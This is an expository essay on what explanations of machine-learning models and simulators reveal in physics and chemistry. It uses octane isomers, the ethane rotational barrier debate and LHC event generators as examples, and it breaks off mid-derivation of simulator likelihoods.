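# Interpreting machine-learning models and simulators in physics and chemistry: what explanations reveal about nature

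## What is being explained: the model, the simulator or nature?

Physicists and chemists increasingly rely on computer programs that predict the behaviour of matter well but whose workings are hard to follow. Some of these programs are neural networks, functions with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers that a computer fits to examples. Others are simulators, which compute outcomes from assumed physical laws. The difficulty of following how such programs reach their outputs is called opacity, and a field of research is devoted to reducing it. The philosopher Claus Beisbart (2026) opens *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence* with AlphaFold 2, a network that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. It has produced structures for more than 200 million proteins, and a high fraction of those that biologists have compared with data are very accurate. Whether it also helps anyone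 understand protein folding is a separate question. Beisbart treats such systems both as things to be understood and as tools for understanding something else, and discussions of "explaining" them often shift from one to the other.

### Models, simulators and surrogates

A supervised model is a function fitted to examples of inputs paired with known outputs. For instance, astronomers fit a function that predicts a galaxy's redshift (the stretching of its light, which indicates distance) from its brightness in a few colours. They fit it to galaxies whose redshifts they have measured precisely, then apply it to the far larger number for which they have only the colours. The model is written $f_\theta(x)$, where $x$ is the input and $\theta$ is the parameters, the numbers that the fitting sets. Fitting, or "training", usually means changing $\theta$ in small steps to reduce some measure of error,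 such as the average squared difference between the outputs and the known answers.

The function can be a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results, applies a simple non-linear function to the sum and passes the outcome to the next layer. With enough units, a network can approximate a very large class of functions. At the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, physicists use networks as "jet taggers", which take data on a jet, a narrow spray of particles, and output a score for the kind of particle that started it.

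A tagger must be trained on jets of known origin, but a detector does not record what started a jet. Physicists therefore usually get their examples from simulators, programs that compute outcomes from assumed laws and approximations. Pythia generates the particles that come out of a collision, and Geant follows them through the material of the detector. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) describes such simulators as mixtures of first-principles physics, phenomenological rules (rules that match observations but are not derived from deeper theory) and free parameters, which are fitted to data.

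When a simulator is too slow, scientists often train a surrogate, a model that reproduces the simulator's results with a fraction of the computation. A standard example in chemistry is a surrogate for density functional theory (DFT), which computes the energy of a group of atoms from the density of their electrons. DFT uses an approximate formula, the functional, for the part of the electrons' interaction that would take too much computation to treat exactly, and chemists have devised many competing functionals. The surrogate, called a machine-learned potential, is often a neural network and is trained on DFT energies. It typically gives the total energy as a sum over atoms, $V(A)=\sum_i v(A_i)$, in which each atom's contribution depends on the arrangement of its neighbours.

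### Three questions about one molecule

Eight carbon atoms and eighteen hydrogen atoms can form several isomers, which are molecules with the same atoms joined differently. In n-octane, the carbons form a single chain. Hexamethylethane is more compact and crowded, with two central carbons that each carry three methyl groups (a carbon with three hydrogens). Chemists compare the stability of such isomers by their heats of formation, where a more negative value means a more stable isomer. *Benchmark thermochemistry of the CnH2n+2 alkane isomers* (Karton, Gruzman and Martin, 2009) reports computed values of −49.71 kilocalories per mole for n-octane and −53.68 for hexamethylethane. The paper's values for this family of molecules typically agree with experiment to within a quarter of a kilocalorie per mole. Hexamethylethane is therefore more stable by about 4 kilocalories per mole, which is small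 compared with the more than 2,300 needed to separate either molecule into atoms.

Suppose chemists train a network on accurate computed energies for many hydrocarbons, and it ranks the two isomers correctly. Someone who asks why hexamethylethane comes out as more stable may want to know why the model gave this output, what pattern the training data contain, or why the molecule really is more stable.

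The question about the model concerns its weights and its input. A correct answer might be that the network assigned contributions to the six methyl groups that were low enough to outweigh those of the two crowded carbons in the middle. Researchers can check this without a laboratory by changing the input or the weights and running the network again. But the answer holds only for that network, because an equally accurate one could produce the same total and divide it differently among the atoms.

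The answer to the question about the data does not depend on which network the chemists trained. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, explain why a model can help to answer it. If training minimises the squared error, the best possible model is the conditional average $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$, which is the mean output $Y$ for each input $X$. A well-trained network approximates this average, so an analyst can recover how the outputs vary with the inputs by treating the network as a whole and ignoring its individual weights. Here the analyst might find that energy falls as branching increases. Freiesleben and colleagues stress that such findings are associations, from which scientists can infer causes only by adding further assumptions.

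The question about the phenomenon, meaning the process in nature rather than any model of it, is why branching makes a molecule more stable. Chemists have not agreed on the answer, and *Radical Stability Paradox*, a paper on the strength of carbon–hydrogen bonds, describes a long-lasting debate. Its own explanation is steric, based on how closely groups of atoms crowd one another: a branched isomer has more of its hydrogens on methyl groups, where there is less crowding and the bonds are stronger. A rival explanation, "protobranching", attributes the stability to an attraction between carbon groups attached to the same carbon atom. Simple counting favours the branched isomer under both explanations. All 18 hydrogens of hexamethylethane are on methyl groups, against 6 in n-octane, and it has 12 pairs of carbons attached to a common neighbour, against 6. Across the octane isomers the two counts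 tend to rise together. A network could therefore predict every isomer's energy correctly, and an analyst could describe the network without error, without settling which explanation is right.

Those two counts also help to show how explaining a model differs from explaining the data. If a chemist fits a model to the number of methyl groups alone, it is unclear whether an explanation of its predictions should give any credit to the carbon pairs, which the model never received but which are correlated with the energy in the data. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) describe the same situation in health records. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, and left out body mass index. Then they used two methods to compute attributions, which give each input a share of the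 responsibility for an output. Body mass index got no share from the method that broke the correlations between inputs, but it got one from the method that kept them, because it is correlated with the inputs that the model did use. Chen and colleagues argue that neither method is right in general. A loan applicant who wants to know why a bank's model turned them down needs an attribution that is true to the model, while a biologist looking for genes that matter in a disease is better off with one that is true to the data.

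Neither version is a causal analysis of the phenomenon. *Local Additive Feature Attribution (2026)*, a survey of the mathematics of these methods, points out that most of them compute associations relative to a chosen reference distribution. Reading the results as causes requires assumptions about how the data arose. Authors rarely state these assumptions, which hold even less often.

### When a simulator supplies the training data

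Suppose the chemists now train the octane network on energies from an ordinary density functional instead of the good energies it has had so far. Many functionals poorly describe dispersion, a weak attraction between electron clouds that matters a good deal in a compact molecule such as hexamethylethane. Karton and colleagues found that without a dispersion correction, most of the functionals they tested wrongly make the straight chain the more stable isomer for the larger alkanes. They also cite earlier work by Stefan Grimme in which the errors in the energy difference between hexamethylethane and straight-chain octane ran from 5.4 to 11.8 kilocalories per mole, more than the difference itself.

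A network that faithfully reproduced such a functional would rank n-octane as the more stable isomer. An analyst could correctly explain that output and correctly report that branching goes with higher energy in the training data, but a chemist would be wrong to take either statement as a fact about octane. The training data come from a simulator, so conclusions about the molecule depend both on how well the network matches the functional and on how well the functional matches the molecule.

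Kellner, Hansen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Errors that matter* that machine-learned potentials often disagree with experiment mainly because of approximations in their reference calculations, while the usual error estimates cover only the difference between the potential and the reference. They trained potentials on five versions of DFT and tuned a weighted mixture of them against measured properties of simple molecules and solids. They used the spread among the mixtures that fit the measurements to estimate the error against experiment. In simulations of 21 liquids that were not used in the tuning, the predictions were about as accurate as the best of the DFT references, and the spread was a usable guide to how reliable the predictions were.

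A surrogate can sometimes be closer to nature than its simulator, although specialists have generally believed otherwise. Dral, Hou and colleagues (2026) give examples in *Can Machine Learning Potentials Be More Accurate Than the Methods They Are Trained On?* They trained one model on energies of ammonia from several quantum-chemical methods of graded accuracy, then applied a standard formula to its outputs that extrapolates from less demanding methods towards the exact result. The average error was 0.017 kilocalories per mole, against 0.085 for the best method in the training set. Both errors were calculated against a still more demanding computation, but extrapolation also improved the prediction of a measured quantity. Ammonia's hydrogens can tunnel from one side of the nitrogen to the other, which splits an energy level by 0.793 wavenumbers (a unit of energy used in spectroscopy). The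 model gave 0.754 with extrapolation and 0.669 without it. The improvement came from what theorists already knew about how the methods relate to one another. There is little reason to expect a surrogate to correct its simulator's mistakes unless someone has put in knowledge of that kind or experimental data.

### Interpretability and explainability

Gambhir and colleagues distinguish interpretability, which concerns a model's structure, from explainability, which concerns its scientific content. In their definitions, a model is interpretable to the extent that a person can understand, or at least approximate, its inner workings and how it reaches its output. It is explainable to the extent that a person can connect what it does to existing knowledge of the domain. Newton's law of gravity would be just as interpretable with a wrong value for the gravitational constant, because the formula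 would be no harder to follow. Their example of an interpretable model that lacks an explanation is the formulas for how density falls off inside a halo of dark matter, the unseen mass that surrounds a galaxy. Astronomers know what each parameter does to the curve but cannot say why the curve has that shape. Explainability in this sense requires some interpretability, since one has to find something in a model before connecting it to physics or chemistry. With the octane network, working out that methyl groups lower its output would be interpretation, and relating this to the strength of carbon–hydrogen bonds would be explanation.

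Many authors do not make this distinction. Gambhir and colleagues say that physicists often use the two words interchangeably, and they leave open whether their own definitions are good. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, likewise record "explainable" as a synonym of "interpretable". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* also separates the words, but it defines interpretability as what a person can predict, check or modify from a model's structure alone, and explanation as a broad family of justifications that includes examples and rules.

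A more practical division is between models that are readable by design and post-hoc explanation, which means analysing a model after training. Freiesleben and colleagues illustrate readability with a linear formula that predicts a pupil's mathematics grade, on a scale of 0 to 20, as 10.46 plus 0.77 for every point by which the pupil's Portuguese grade exceeds the average. A three-layer network that used all the available information about the pupils cut the mean squared error from 16.0 to 8.9, partly because it had many more inputs, but no single weight in it corresponds to anything about a pupil. Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, rate the readability of common methods on their own five-point scale, giving linear regression 5, decision trees 4 and neural networks 1.

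Researchers rely mainly on post-hoc methods to explain a model at the low end of that scale. Some of these methods compute attributions, and others fit a simpler formula to the model's outputs so that researchers can study the formula instead. Many scientific models lie in between. For example, in a machine-learned potential that adds up atomic contributions, one can see how much each atom contributed but not how the model arrived at that contribution. Researchers disagree about how deeply machine-learned models differ from classical ones. Gambhir and colleagues hold that they differ only in size. Freiesleben and colleagues see a difference in kind, because each part of a classical model usually represents something in the world, while a network represents the world only as a whole.

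Scientists usually give two reasons for wanting interpretable models. One is trust, since physicists who can see that a jet tagger relies on real features of jets and not on some quirk of the simulator may feel safer using it on real collisions, although it is disputed whether trust depends on this. The other is insight, the hope that a network which predicts well has picked up some regularity that people have missed. Freiesleben and colleagues observe that the two aims call for opposite attitudes. Someone auditing a model is suspicious of it and checks it against what is already known, while someone looking for insight has to trust the model enough to learn from it, which they consider reasonable only after several rounds of auditing. Wetzel and colleagues caution that interpreting an algorithm correctly does not necessarily bring understanding of the phenomenon, and philosophers disagree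 about what more is needed.

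## Why does an accurate quantum-chemical calculation not say why a molecule behaves as it does?

Chemists had accurate predictions without agreed explanations long before they trained neural networks. A quantum-chemical program works from known physical laws, and its developers can account for every step. For small molecules, its results can be about as reliable as measurements. Yet chemists who accept the same computed energy may disagree about what causes it. One of their longest disputes concerns ethane, a molecule of eight atoms.

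### From the Schrödinger equation to an energy

The input to a calculation is a list of atomic nuclei and their positions, together with the number of electrons. The program then looks for an approximate solution of the Schrödinger equation,

$$\hat H\Psi = E\Psi,\qquad \hat H = \hat T_e + \hat V_{Ne} + \hat V_{ee} + V_{NN}.$$

Here $E$ is the energy and $\Psi$ is the wavefunction, whose square gives the probability of finding the electrons in a given arrangement. The four terms of $\hat H$ are the kinetic energy of the electrons, the attraction between nuclei and electrons, the repulsion among the electrons, and the repulsion among the nuclei. The nuclei stay fixed, a good approximation because they are much heavier than electrons.

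Ethane has 18 electrons, so its wavefunction depends on 54 spatial coordinates. Nobody can solve the Schrödinger equation for it exactly, because every electron repels every other. The simplest of the standard wavefunction methods, Hartree–Fock, gives each electron an orbital (a function that describes one electron) and accounts only for the average repulsion from the others. The program adjusts the orbitals until the energy is as low as possible. This usually recovers more than 99 per cent of the total energy, but the remainder, called the correlation energy, is large by chemical standards. More accurate methods recover most of it by mixing in other configurations (ways of distributing the electrons among the orbitals). The computing time grows steeply with the size of the molecule. CCSD(T), the method chemists trust most, takes about 128 times as long in its standard form for a molecule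 twice as large.

Density functional theory avoids the 54 coordinates by working with the electron density $\rho(\mathbf r)$, which depends on only three coordinates however many electrons there are. It writes the energy as

$$E[\rho] = T_s[\rho] + \int v(\mathbf r)\,\rho(\mathbf r)\,d\mathbf r + J[\rho] + E_{xc}[\rho] + V_{NN}.$$

$T_s$ is the kinetic energy of imaginary, non-interacting electrons with the same density. The integral is the attraction to the nuclei, and $J$ is the classical repulsion of the electron cloud with itself. Everything else goes into the exchange–correlation energy, $E_{xc}$, which the competing functionals approximate.

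Either kind of method gives one energy for one arrangement of the nuclei. Chemists repeat the calculation for other arrangements to map out an energy surface, in which the valleys are stable shapes and the passes between them are barriers. None of these equations contains a term for a bond, for strain or for steric repulsion. Orbitals come closest to such concepts, but they are not unique. Asturiol, Salvador and Mayer (2009), in *Dissecting the Hindered Rotation of Ethane*, point out that one can replace the occupied orbitals of a Hartree–Fock wavefunction with mixtures of one another without changing the wavefunction. One choice spreads every orbital over the whole molecule, while another gives roughly one orbital per bond. Weinhold (2023) notes in *Noncovalent Interaction* that the choice does not affect the density or any other measurable property. Chemists therefore have to add their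 own definition of a bond to find bonds in the output.

### Dirac's programme

In 1929 the physicist Paul Dirac wrote that the laws behind all of chemistry were completely known, and that the only difficulty was that the equations were too complicated to solve. In *Simulation vs. Understanding*, Roald Hoffmann and Jean-Paul Malrieu (2020) observe that people often stop quoting him there. In his next sentence, Dirac asked for approximate methods that could explain in broad outline how complicated atoms and molecules behave, with a manageable amount of calculation. Hoffmann and Malrieu have each spent more than half a century in theoretical chemistry, and they complain in their three-part essay that the field has come to pursue numbers at the expense of such explanations.

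Hoffmann and Malrieu offer two working definitions of understanding, both Hoffmann's. Under the first, someone understands an observable if they know which physical mechanisms contribute to it and roughly how much each contributes. People understand the drying of a towel in this sense, because they know that wringing it out, sunshine and wind all help, and that shining a torch on it does not. Under the second, a chemist understands a molecule if they can predict the result of a reliable calculation qualitatively before running it. Hoffmann and Malrieu give the example of a researcher who has computed a molecule's dipole moment, a measure of how unevenly its charge is spread, so accurately that experimenters have to revise their measurement. A colleague asks whether replacing one of the hydrogens with a nitro group would raise or lower the dipole moment. If the researcher has to go back to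 the computer to find out, Hoffmann and Malrieu would say that neither the researcher nor the computer understands the molecule.

Hoffmann and Malrieu argue that pursuing prediction can lead researchers away from explanation. A prediction can come from a chain of causes that someone has worked out, or from a correlation that nobody can explain. Success is satisfying in both cases, so agreement with experiment can gradually become the only aim. Greater accuracy can also make an explanation harder to find. They remark that after the most exact calculation, one often has to return to a cruder description to identify the effects at work.

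Hoffmann's own experience shows how well a program can predict structures without explaining them. Guided by the periodic table and related compounds, his group proposed about 13 crystal structures for silane, SiH₄, under high pressure. After the group published its best one, two other researchers found a more stable structure with a program that tries random arrangements. Every time the group and a structure-searching program have disagreed, the program has found the more stable structure. The group now uses such programs and sees its own contribution as recognising, for instance, that the hydrogen atoms in the more stable silane structure form bridges like those in the well-known molecule diborane.

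For many purposes, a number is arguably enough. Astronomers who identify molecules in space from computed spectral lines do not need an explanation of the lines. The second definition also has a weakness, since a chemist with a false picture could pass the test if the picture happened to give the right trends. Hoffmann and Malrieu concede that a mistaken understanding can be as satisfying as a correct one, which is why they want chemists to keep computing. Early in Hoffmann's career, a calculation on the ring molecule pyrazine put two orbitals in an unexpected order, and his group explained this by the two nitrogen atoms interacting through the bonds between them. If the order had been an artefact of the method, the explanation would have been worthless.

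As a remedy, the third part of the essay proposes alternating between theory and computation. Malrieu's example is a molecule with two copper atoms, each with one unpaired electron. The aim is to explain the small energy difference between the states with parallel and opposed spins. A model with just two electrons in two orbitals gave 10 to 20 per cent of the measured value. Including other effects suggested by theory brought the result to about two thirds. Malrieu's group then added a class of configurations that, according to the theory, should have made no difference, and recovered almost all of the missing third. Other chemists adopted the method because its numbers were reliable, but the group worked out only later why it succeeded. The original orbitals were too tightly confined to the copper atoms, because the earlier calculations had left out how the other electrons respond when an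 electron jumps between a copper atom and its neighbours. The same diagnosis, which nobody could have reached from the accurate number alone, explained why standard calculations on chains of alternating single and double bonds exaggerate the difference between the two bond lengths.

By 2025 the numerical half of Dirac's programme was well advanced. In the Max-Planck-Institut für Kohlenforschung's *100 years of quantum chemistry*, the institute's managing director, Frank Neese, recalls that in 2013 it became possible to treat an entire protein with quantum-chemical methods. He calls this a major milestone but says it "did not teach us anything new about the protein itself". Part of the reason is that a protein's behaviour also depends on its solvent, on entropy and on the many shapes it can take, which are often harder to compute than the energy of the electrons. Neese also argues that accurate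 predictions cannot replace understanding, and that chemists still need simplified models as a language for thinking and designing experiments.

Schwarz, Frenking and Pan (2025), in *Clarification of Some Bonding Concepts*, go further and separate science's task of describing what happens in nature from the task of explaining why it happens. The laws of quantum mechanics are enough for the description. To explain why, people divide the total change into a large part they can understand and a small remainder they can neglect. Nature does not determine this division, and there may be one good way to make it, several, or none. This is a problem for Hoffmann's first definition, because a chemist can know the size of each mechanism only if the energy divides into mechanisms in a definite way.

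### The rotational barrier of ethane

Ethane consists of two methyl groups that can rotate around the single bond joining them. In the staggered shape, seen along the bond, the hydrogens at one end sit in the gaps between those at the other. In the eclipsed shape, they line up. The eclipsed shape is higher in energy by 2.875 kilocalories per mole. Chemists have known of a barrier to rotation of about this size since the 1930s, and even very simple calculations reproduce it. Asturiol and colleagues obtained 2.88 with one of the smallest sets of functions used to build orbitals.

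There are two competing explanations for why the staggered shape has less energy than the eclipsed one. The steric explanation rests on the Pauli principle, which prevents electrons of the same spin from occupying the same state. When filled orbitals on the two methyl groups overlap, the electrons must therefore occupy states with more kinetic energy. The overlap is greater in the eclipsed shape, so its energy rises more. The other explanation is hyperconjugation, in which electrons from a carbon–hydrogen bond on one methyl group spread partly into an empty "antibonding" orbital on the other. This lowers the energy, most of all in the staggered shape.

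Textbooks favoured the steric account. *Conformational energies of reference organic molecules* (2023) dates the challenge to this account to 2001, when two chemists credited hyperconjugation instead. They removed interactions from the calculation one after another and let the molecule settle into its preferred shape each time. Without hyperconjugation the molecule became eclipsed, but whether the calculation included repulsion made no difference to the preferred shape. Weinhold, who still defends the hyperconjugation account, describes the reasoning behind such deletions: if a phenomenon disappears when one recalculates the molecule without a certain orbital interaction, that interaction is its cause.

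In *The case for steric repulsion causing the staggered conformation of ethane*, Bickelhaupt and Baerends (2003) replied that chemists had no reason to abandon the older explanation. Energy decomposition analysis, which builds the molecule from fragments in three steps, supports their side. For ethane, the fragments are two methyl groups, already in the shapes they have in the molecule.

- The analyst puts the fragments in place without letting their electron clouds change. The classical attraction and repulsion between the frozen charges is the electrostatic term.
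- The analyst makes the combined wavefunction obey the Pauli principle. The energy rises, and the rise is the Pauli term.
- The orbitals relax to their final form and the energy falls. This fall is the orbital term, which covers the formation of the carbon–carbon bond, the distortion of each fragment's cloud and hyperconjugation.

If $E_0$ is the energy of the separate fragments, $E_1$ and $E_2$ the energies after the first two steps and $E_3$ the energy of the finished molecule, then

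$$E_3 - E_0 = (E_1 - E_0) + (E_2 - E_1) + (E_3 - E_2).$$

The intermediate energies cancel, so they don't affect the total. But $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the energies of states that no molecule is ever in, and choosing different intermediate states gives different terms. To explain the barrier, an analyst computes the terms for both shapes and subtracts one set from the other. *On the origin of internal rotation in ammonia borane* (2014) reports such an analysis of ethane and attributes the barrier to Pauli repulsion between the carbon–hydrogen bonds, as Bickelhaupt had.

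The deletion method starts from a different reference state, in which each electron pair stays in its own bond, as in the line drawings of introductory chemistry. Schwarz and colleagues object that for ethane this state lies about 150 kilojoules per mole above the real molecule, while the rotation barrier is only 12. The method treats hyperconjugation as a correction to the reference state, so the corrections are about ten times larger than the barrier they are supposed to explain. In this framework, the staggered shape even has more Pauli repulsion than the eclipsed one, the reverse of what the steric explanation requires.

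Critics also object to the steric side's reference state because its fragments have overlapping orbitals. They argue that such a state cannot correspond to any legitimate quantum-mechanical energy operator, which would make its energies physically meaningless. Asturiol and colleagues reject this argument because it would also rule out the standard theories of the forces between molecules.

Another approach avoids imaginary states by comparing only the energy terms in the Schrödinger equation. Schwarz and colleagues did this for two versions of the rotation. In the rigid version, one methyl group turns while all bond lengths and angles stay fixed. In the relaxed version, which is the real one, they adjust, and the carbon–carbon bond lengthens by about one per cent.

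| Change from staggered to eclipsed (kJ/mol) | Rigid rotation | Relaxed rotation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Kinetic energy of the electrons | +25.5 | −12 |
| Attraction between nuclei and electrons | −69 | +864 |
| Repulsion between nuclei | +22 | −440 |
| Repulsion between electrons | +34 | −400 |
| Total | +12.5 | +12 |

The totals nearly agree, but every individual term changes sign. In the relaxed rotation, changes of hundreds of kilojoules almost cancel to leave the barrier, and a chemist could not guess the sign of the remainder from those changes. The fall in kinetic energy doesn't identify the cause of the barrier, because the virial theorem requires it whatever the cause. The theorem makes the electrons' kinetic energy equal to minus the total energy at any energy minimum or saddle point, so if the total rises by 12 kilojoules, the kinetic energy must fall by 12.

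Schwarz and colleagues therefore base their explanation on the rigid rotation and treat the lengthening of the bond as a side effect. They point out that rigid rotation gives a very similar barrier at any typical single-bond length. During rigid rotation, the potential energy falls because the extra attraction between nuclei and electrons outweighs the extra repulsion. The total energy still rises because the kinetic energy increases, which they attribute to the Pauli principle. So they support the steric explanation, but not the common textbook version in which electron clouds repel each other electrically. Their argument is persuasive if one accepts the rigid molecule as the right halfway point, which is again a choice.

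### What later work settled

The most useful evidence comes from methods that do not share a reference state. Asturiol and colleagues divided the energy of the finished molecule among its atoms and pairs of atoms, without building it from fragments. Repulsion between hydrogens on opposite methyl groups accounted for more than 70 per cent of the barrier. The changes in the carbon–carbon and carbon–hydrogen bonds that they associate with hyperconjugation were individually larger, but nearly cancelled, leaving 0.9 kilocalories per mole in favour of the staggered shape. Three other groups had used different schemes and obtained 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 for this difference. Asturiol and colleagues also built a crude wavefunction in which electrons could not spread from one bond to another. It still gave a barrier of 2.4 to 2.5 kilocalories per mole, about three quarters of the full Hartree–Fock value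 for the same fixed geometry.

Most specialists now accept that steric effects and hyperconjugation both favour the staggered shape, and that the steric contribution is larger. *Conformational energies of reference organic molecules* summarises the debate the same way. The agreement covers only the difference between the two shapes. Asturiol and colleagues decline to give an absolute amount of hyperconjugation for either shape, because any such figure depends heavily on the reference state.

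Weinhold still explains rotation barriers by electrons shared between orbitals. Staemmler and Franke (2026), in *Why is the eclipsed form of dimethylacetylene more stable than its staggered*, refuse to use either that concept or "steric repulsion", which they say mixes several effects in unclear proportions. They rely only on the kinetic and potential energies that quantum mechanics defines. In their account of ethane, electrons in the staggered shape can extend a little into the gaps between the bonds opposite, which makes the wavefunction smoother and lowers its kinetic energy. Schwarz and colleagues attribute the same rise in kinetic energy during a rigid rotation to the Pauli principle, so the disagreement is partly about terminology.

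Schwarz and colleagues think people often make the mistake of rejecting a rival explanation because their own is acceptable. They seem to be right about ethane, within limits. The schemes give different values for hyperconjugation's contribution, but the calculations conflict with claims that it contributes nothing or that electrical repulsion between the electron clouds causes the barrier. A more accurate energy would not settle this dispute or the similar one over branched octanes.

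### Concepts that predict trends

This doesn't trouble many chemists, who reply that a concept can be useful without having a unique value because it is meant to carry over from one molecule to the next. A computed energy applies to one molecule in one shape. Hoffmann and Malrieu argue that qualitative ideas, such as classifying groups of atoms by whether they donate or withdraw electrons, apply far more widely than any single numerical result. The simple model of two electrons in two orbitals did badly on the copper compound when Malrieu's group computed it directly. But Hoffmann and two colleagues had earlier used it to predict how the bond angles in such compounds affect the sign and strength of the magnetic coupling. The model worked for them because they used adjusted energies instead of computed ones. Malrieu's long calculations later produced similar values, which showed why the adjustment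 was justified.

Hoffmann also proposed a way to think about the odd sodium chlorides that computers predict at high pressure. He treats NaCl₃, for example, as ordinary salt combined with chlorine molecules, in which each chloride ion attaches to a chlorine molecule to form a chain of three atoms. The scheme connects many structures to familiar chemistry, but chemists still have to run the program to find out whether NaCl₄ is stable.

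When a concept predicts trends correctly, that is evidence that it has captured something, but weaker evidence about causes. Two rival concepts often predict the same trend, and only molecules for which their predictions differ can distinguish them. One such molecule is 2-butyne, or dimethylacetylene, which is ethane with two triply bonded carbon atoms inserted between the methyl groups. The methyl groups are then too far apart to repel each other appreciably, so the steric account of ethane implies almost no barrier to rotation, and the barrier is indeed only 0.017 kilocalories per mole. But 2-butyne, unlike ethane, is more stable in the eclipsed shape, which repulsion cannot explain. Hyperconjugation through the triple bond would favour that shape. Staemmler and Franke call this explanation convincing at first sight but reject it, because lower energies for some orbitals do not guarantee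 a lower total energy. They attribute the preference to the kinetic energy of the electrons around the triple bond, which rises by 0.126 kilocalories per mole in a rigid rotation to the staggered shape.

Hoffmann and Malrieu warn that a model can become so useful that people take it for a direct picture of reality. Their example is the simple energy formulas for magnetic molecules. Chemists adopted these before anyone had derived them from quantum mechanics, and came to treat the adjustable parameters as tangible things. Theorists later derived the formulas, but no comparable derivation singles out one measure of steric repulsion or hyperconjugation.

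### Learned density functionals

In all these disputes, chemists have at least known what the program computes. That is less true of recent work on the exchange–correlation energy, $E_{xc}$. Conventional functionals are formulas written by people, although some contain many fitted parameters. Hoffmann and Malrieu avoid the label "first principles" partly because such programs contain large assumptions. A learned functional replaces the formula with a neural network. Skala, which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2025, computes $E_{xc}$ from the electron density and related quantities at points throughout the molecule. Its developers trained it largely on energies from accurate wavefunction methods, so that a density functional calculation could approach the accuracy of those methods with much less computation.

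A learned functional gives chemists more to interpret than a machine-learned potential, which skips the electrons and splits the energy arbitrarily among the atoms. The program still computes orbitals and a density, and every other term in the energy keeps its known formula. Chemists could therefore carry out an energy decomposition of ethane much as before, and they would face the same choice of reference states. However, a learned functional's errors are harder to trace, because the theorist has to find the fault in the training data or the network's weights. Errors in a conventional functional can often be traced to a known omission in the formula, such as the missing dispersion in the octane example.

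## Why are particle-collision simulators hard to interpret when the theory behind them is known?

Programs that simulate particle collisions start from a well-tested theory, as do programs that compute the energies of molecules. Quantum chromodynamics (QCD) describes quarks and gluons, the constituents of protons, and the strong force between them. But an event generator, the program that simulates a collision, makes thousands of random choices and switches from theory to models partway through, whereas a quantum-chemical program solves one set of equations for one arrangement of atoms. A physicist can read every line of an event generator's code and still not know which random choices could have produced a given collision, or whether the program's steps happen in nature.

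### One simulated collision

Suppose a quark from one proton collides with a gluon from another at the Large Hadron Collider, producing a Z boson and a quark. Three general-purpose generators, Pythia, Herwig and Sherpa, can simulate this, and all of them work in stages. *The Physics of Herwig 7* (Bellm, Bewick and colleagues, 2025) justifies this division by the very different energies and distances involved.

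The high-energy interaction that produces the Z boson is called the hard scattering. The generator calculates its probability from theory, usually keeping only the first one or two terms of a series in powers of the strong coupling, the number that sets the strength of the strong force. Even this calculation depends on measurements, because physicists fit to data how a proton's momentum is divided among its quarks and gluons.

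The outgoing quark carries colour, the strong force's counterpart of electric charge, so it emits gluons, which emit more gluons or split into a quark and an antiquark. The generator simulates this stage, called the parton shower, by adding particles one at a time at random, with probabilities derived from an approximation to QCD. The programmers have to decide which quantity orders the emissions, at what energy the shower stops, and what value to use for the strong coupling. There is only one strong coupling in nature, but Gras, Höche and colleagues (2017) note in *Systematics of quark/gluon tagging* that its default value differs between generators and sometimes between parts of the same generator.

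At energies of about one gigaelectronvolt, roughly the energy in a proton's mass, the force becomes so strong that the series no longer works. Quarks and gluons then combine into hadrons, such as protons and pions, in a step called hadronisation that nobody has derived from QCD. Buckley, Butterworth and colleagues (2011), in *General-purpose event generators for LHC physics*, describe the available models as "inspired by QCD", with more free parameters than the models of earlier stages. Even a complete calculation might not satisfy everyone as an explanation. Gambhir and colleagues count the formation of hadrons among the collective phenomena that remain hard to explain even when the microscopic physics is fully known.

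Pythia uses the string model, in which the field between a separating quark and antiquark forms a narrow tube whose energy grows with its length. The tube breaks wherever a new quark–antiquark pair appears, and the pieces become hadrons. Herwig uses the cluster model, in which every gluon left over from the shower splits into a quark–antiquark pair. Neighbouring quarks and antiquarks then join into colourless clusters, which decay into hadrons.

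Other constituents of the two protons usually collide as well, and generators use further models for the gentler of these collisions. Many of the new hadrons decay almost at once. Geant then simulates the detector's response. It can use well-tested theory for electrons and photons, but it needs models and measured reaction rates when a hadron hits an atomic nucleus. This produces simulated signals in the same form as real data.

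Physicists "tune" a simulator's free parameters by choosing values, generating events, comparing them with measurements and trying again. *Road map for the tuning of hadronic interaction models* (2025) puts the number of parameters in a generator at tens to hundreds. Tuning takes a lot of computing. The first scan in *Sequential retuning of PYTHIA 8.316 to a global soft-QCD basis* (2026) covered five parameters at 21 combinations of values, with three million simulated collisions for each. Tuning also makes it harder to separate the effects of the theory from those of the model. *Testing and Tuning the Interleaved QCD+QED+EW Angular-Ordered Shower in Herwig 7* (2026) fits 14 parameters together, including the strong coupling in the shower and the thresholds at which clusters break up during hadronisation. The fitted hadronisation settings can therefore compensate for an error in the shower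 and hide it.

### Inferring the hidden steps

Running a generator forward is easy, because each run needs only one set of random choices. Write $\theta$ for the parameters, $z$ for all the choices in a run and $x$ for what the detector records. The probability of recording $x$ is

$$p(x\mid\theta)=\int p(x,z\mid\theta)\,dz,$$

an integral over every run that the program could make. As a function of $\theta$, this is the likelihood, which statisticians would normally use to find the parameters that best fit the data. The quantity inside the integral is manageable, since for a single run it is a product of probabilities that the program specifies. But there are far too many possible runs. In experiments with Sherpa, Baydin, Heinrich and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Probabilistic Inference in the Quest for Physics Beyond the Standard Model*, came across about 24,000 distinct points at which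 the program could draw a random number. The number of draws has no upper limit, because Sherpa repeats some of them until it gets an acceptable value. No formula gives the integral, and no grid of values could cover a space with so many dimensions.

Counting how often the simulator produces $x$ does not work either. Even the simplified detector in these experiments had 24,500 cells, and practically no simulated event will match an observed one in all of them. Physicists usually avoid the problem by reducing each event to a handful of variables and comparing their distributions in simulated and real data. This discards information, and it doesn't reveal what happened in any particular collision. For that they would need the probability of each set of hidden steps given the observation,

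$$p(z\mid x,\theta)=\frac{p(x,z\mid\theta)}{p(x\mid\theta)},$$

which has the same integral in the denominator.

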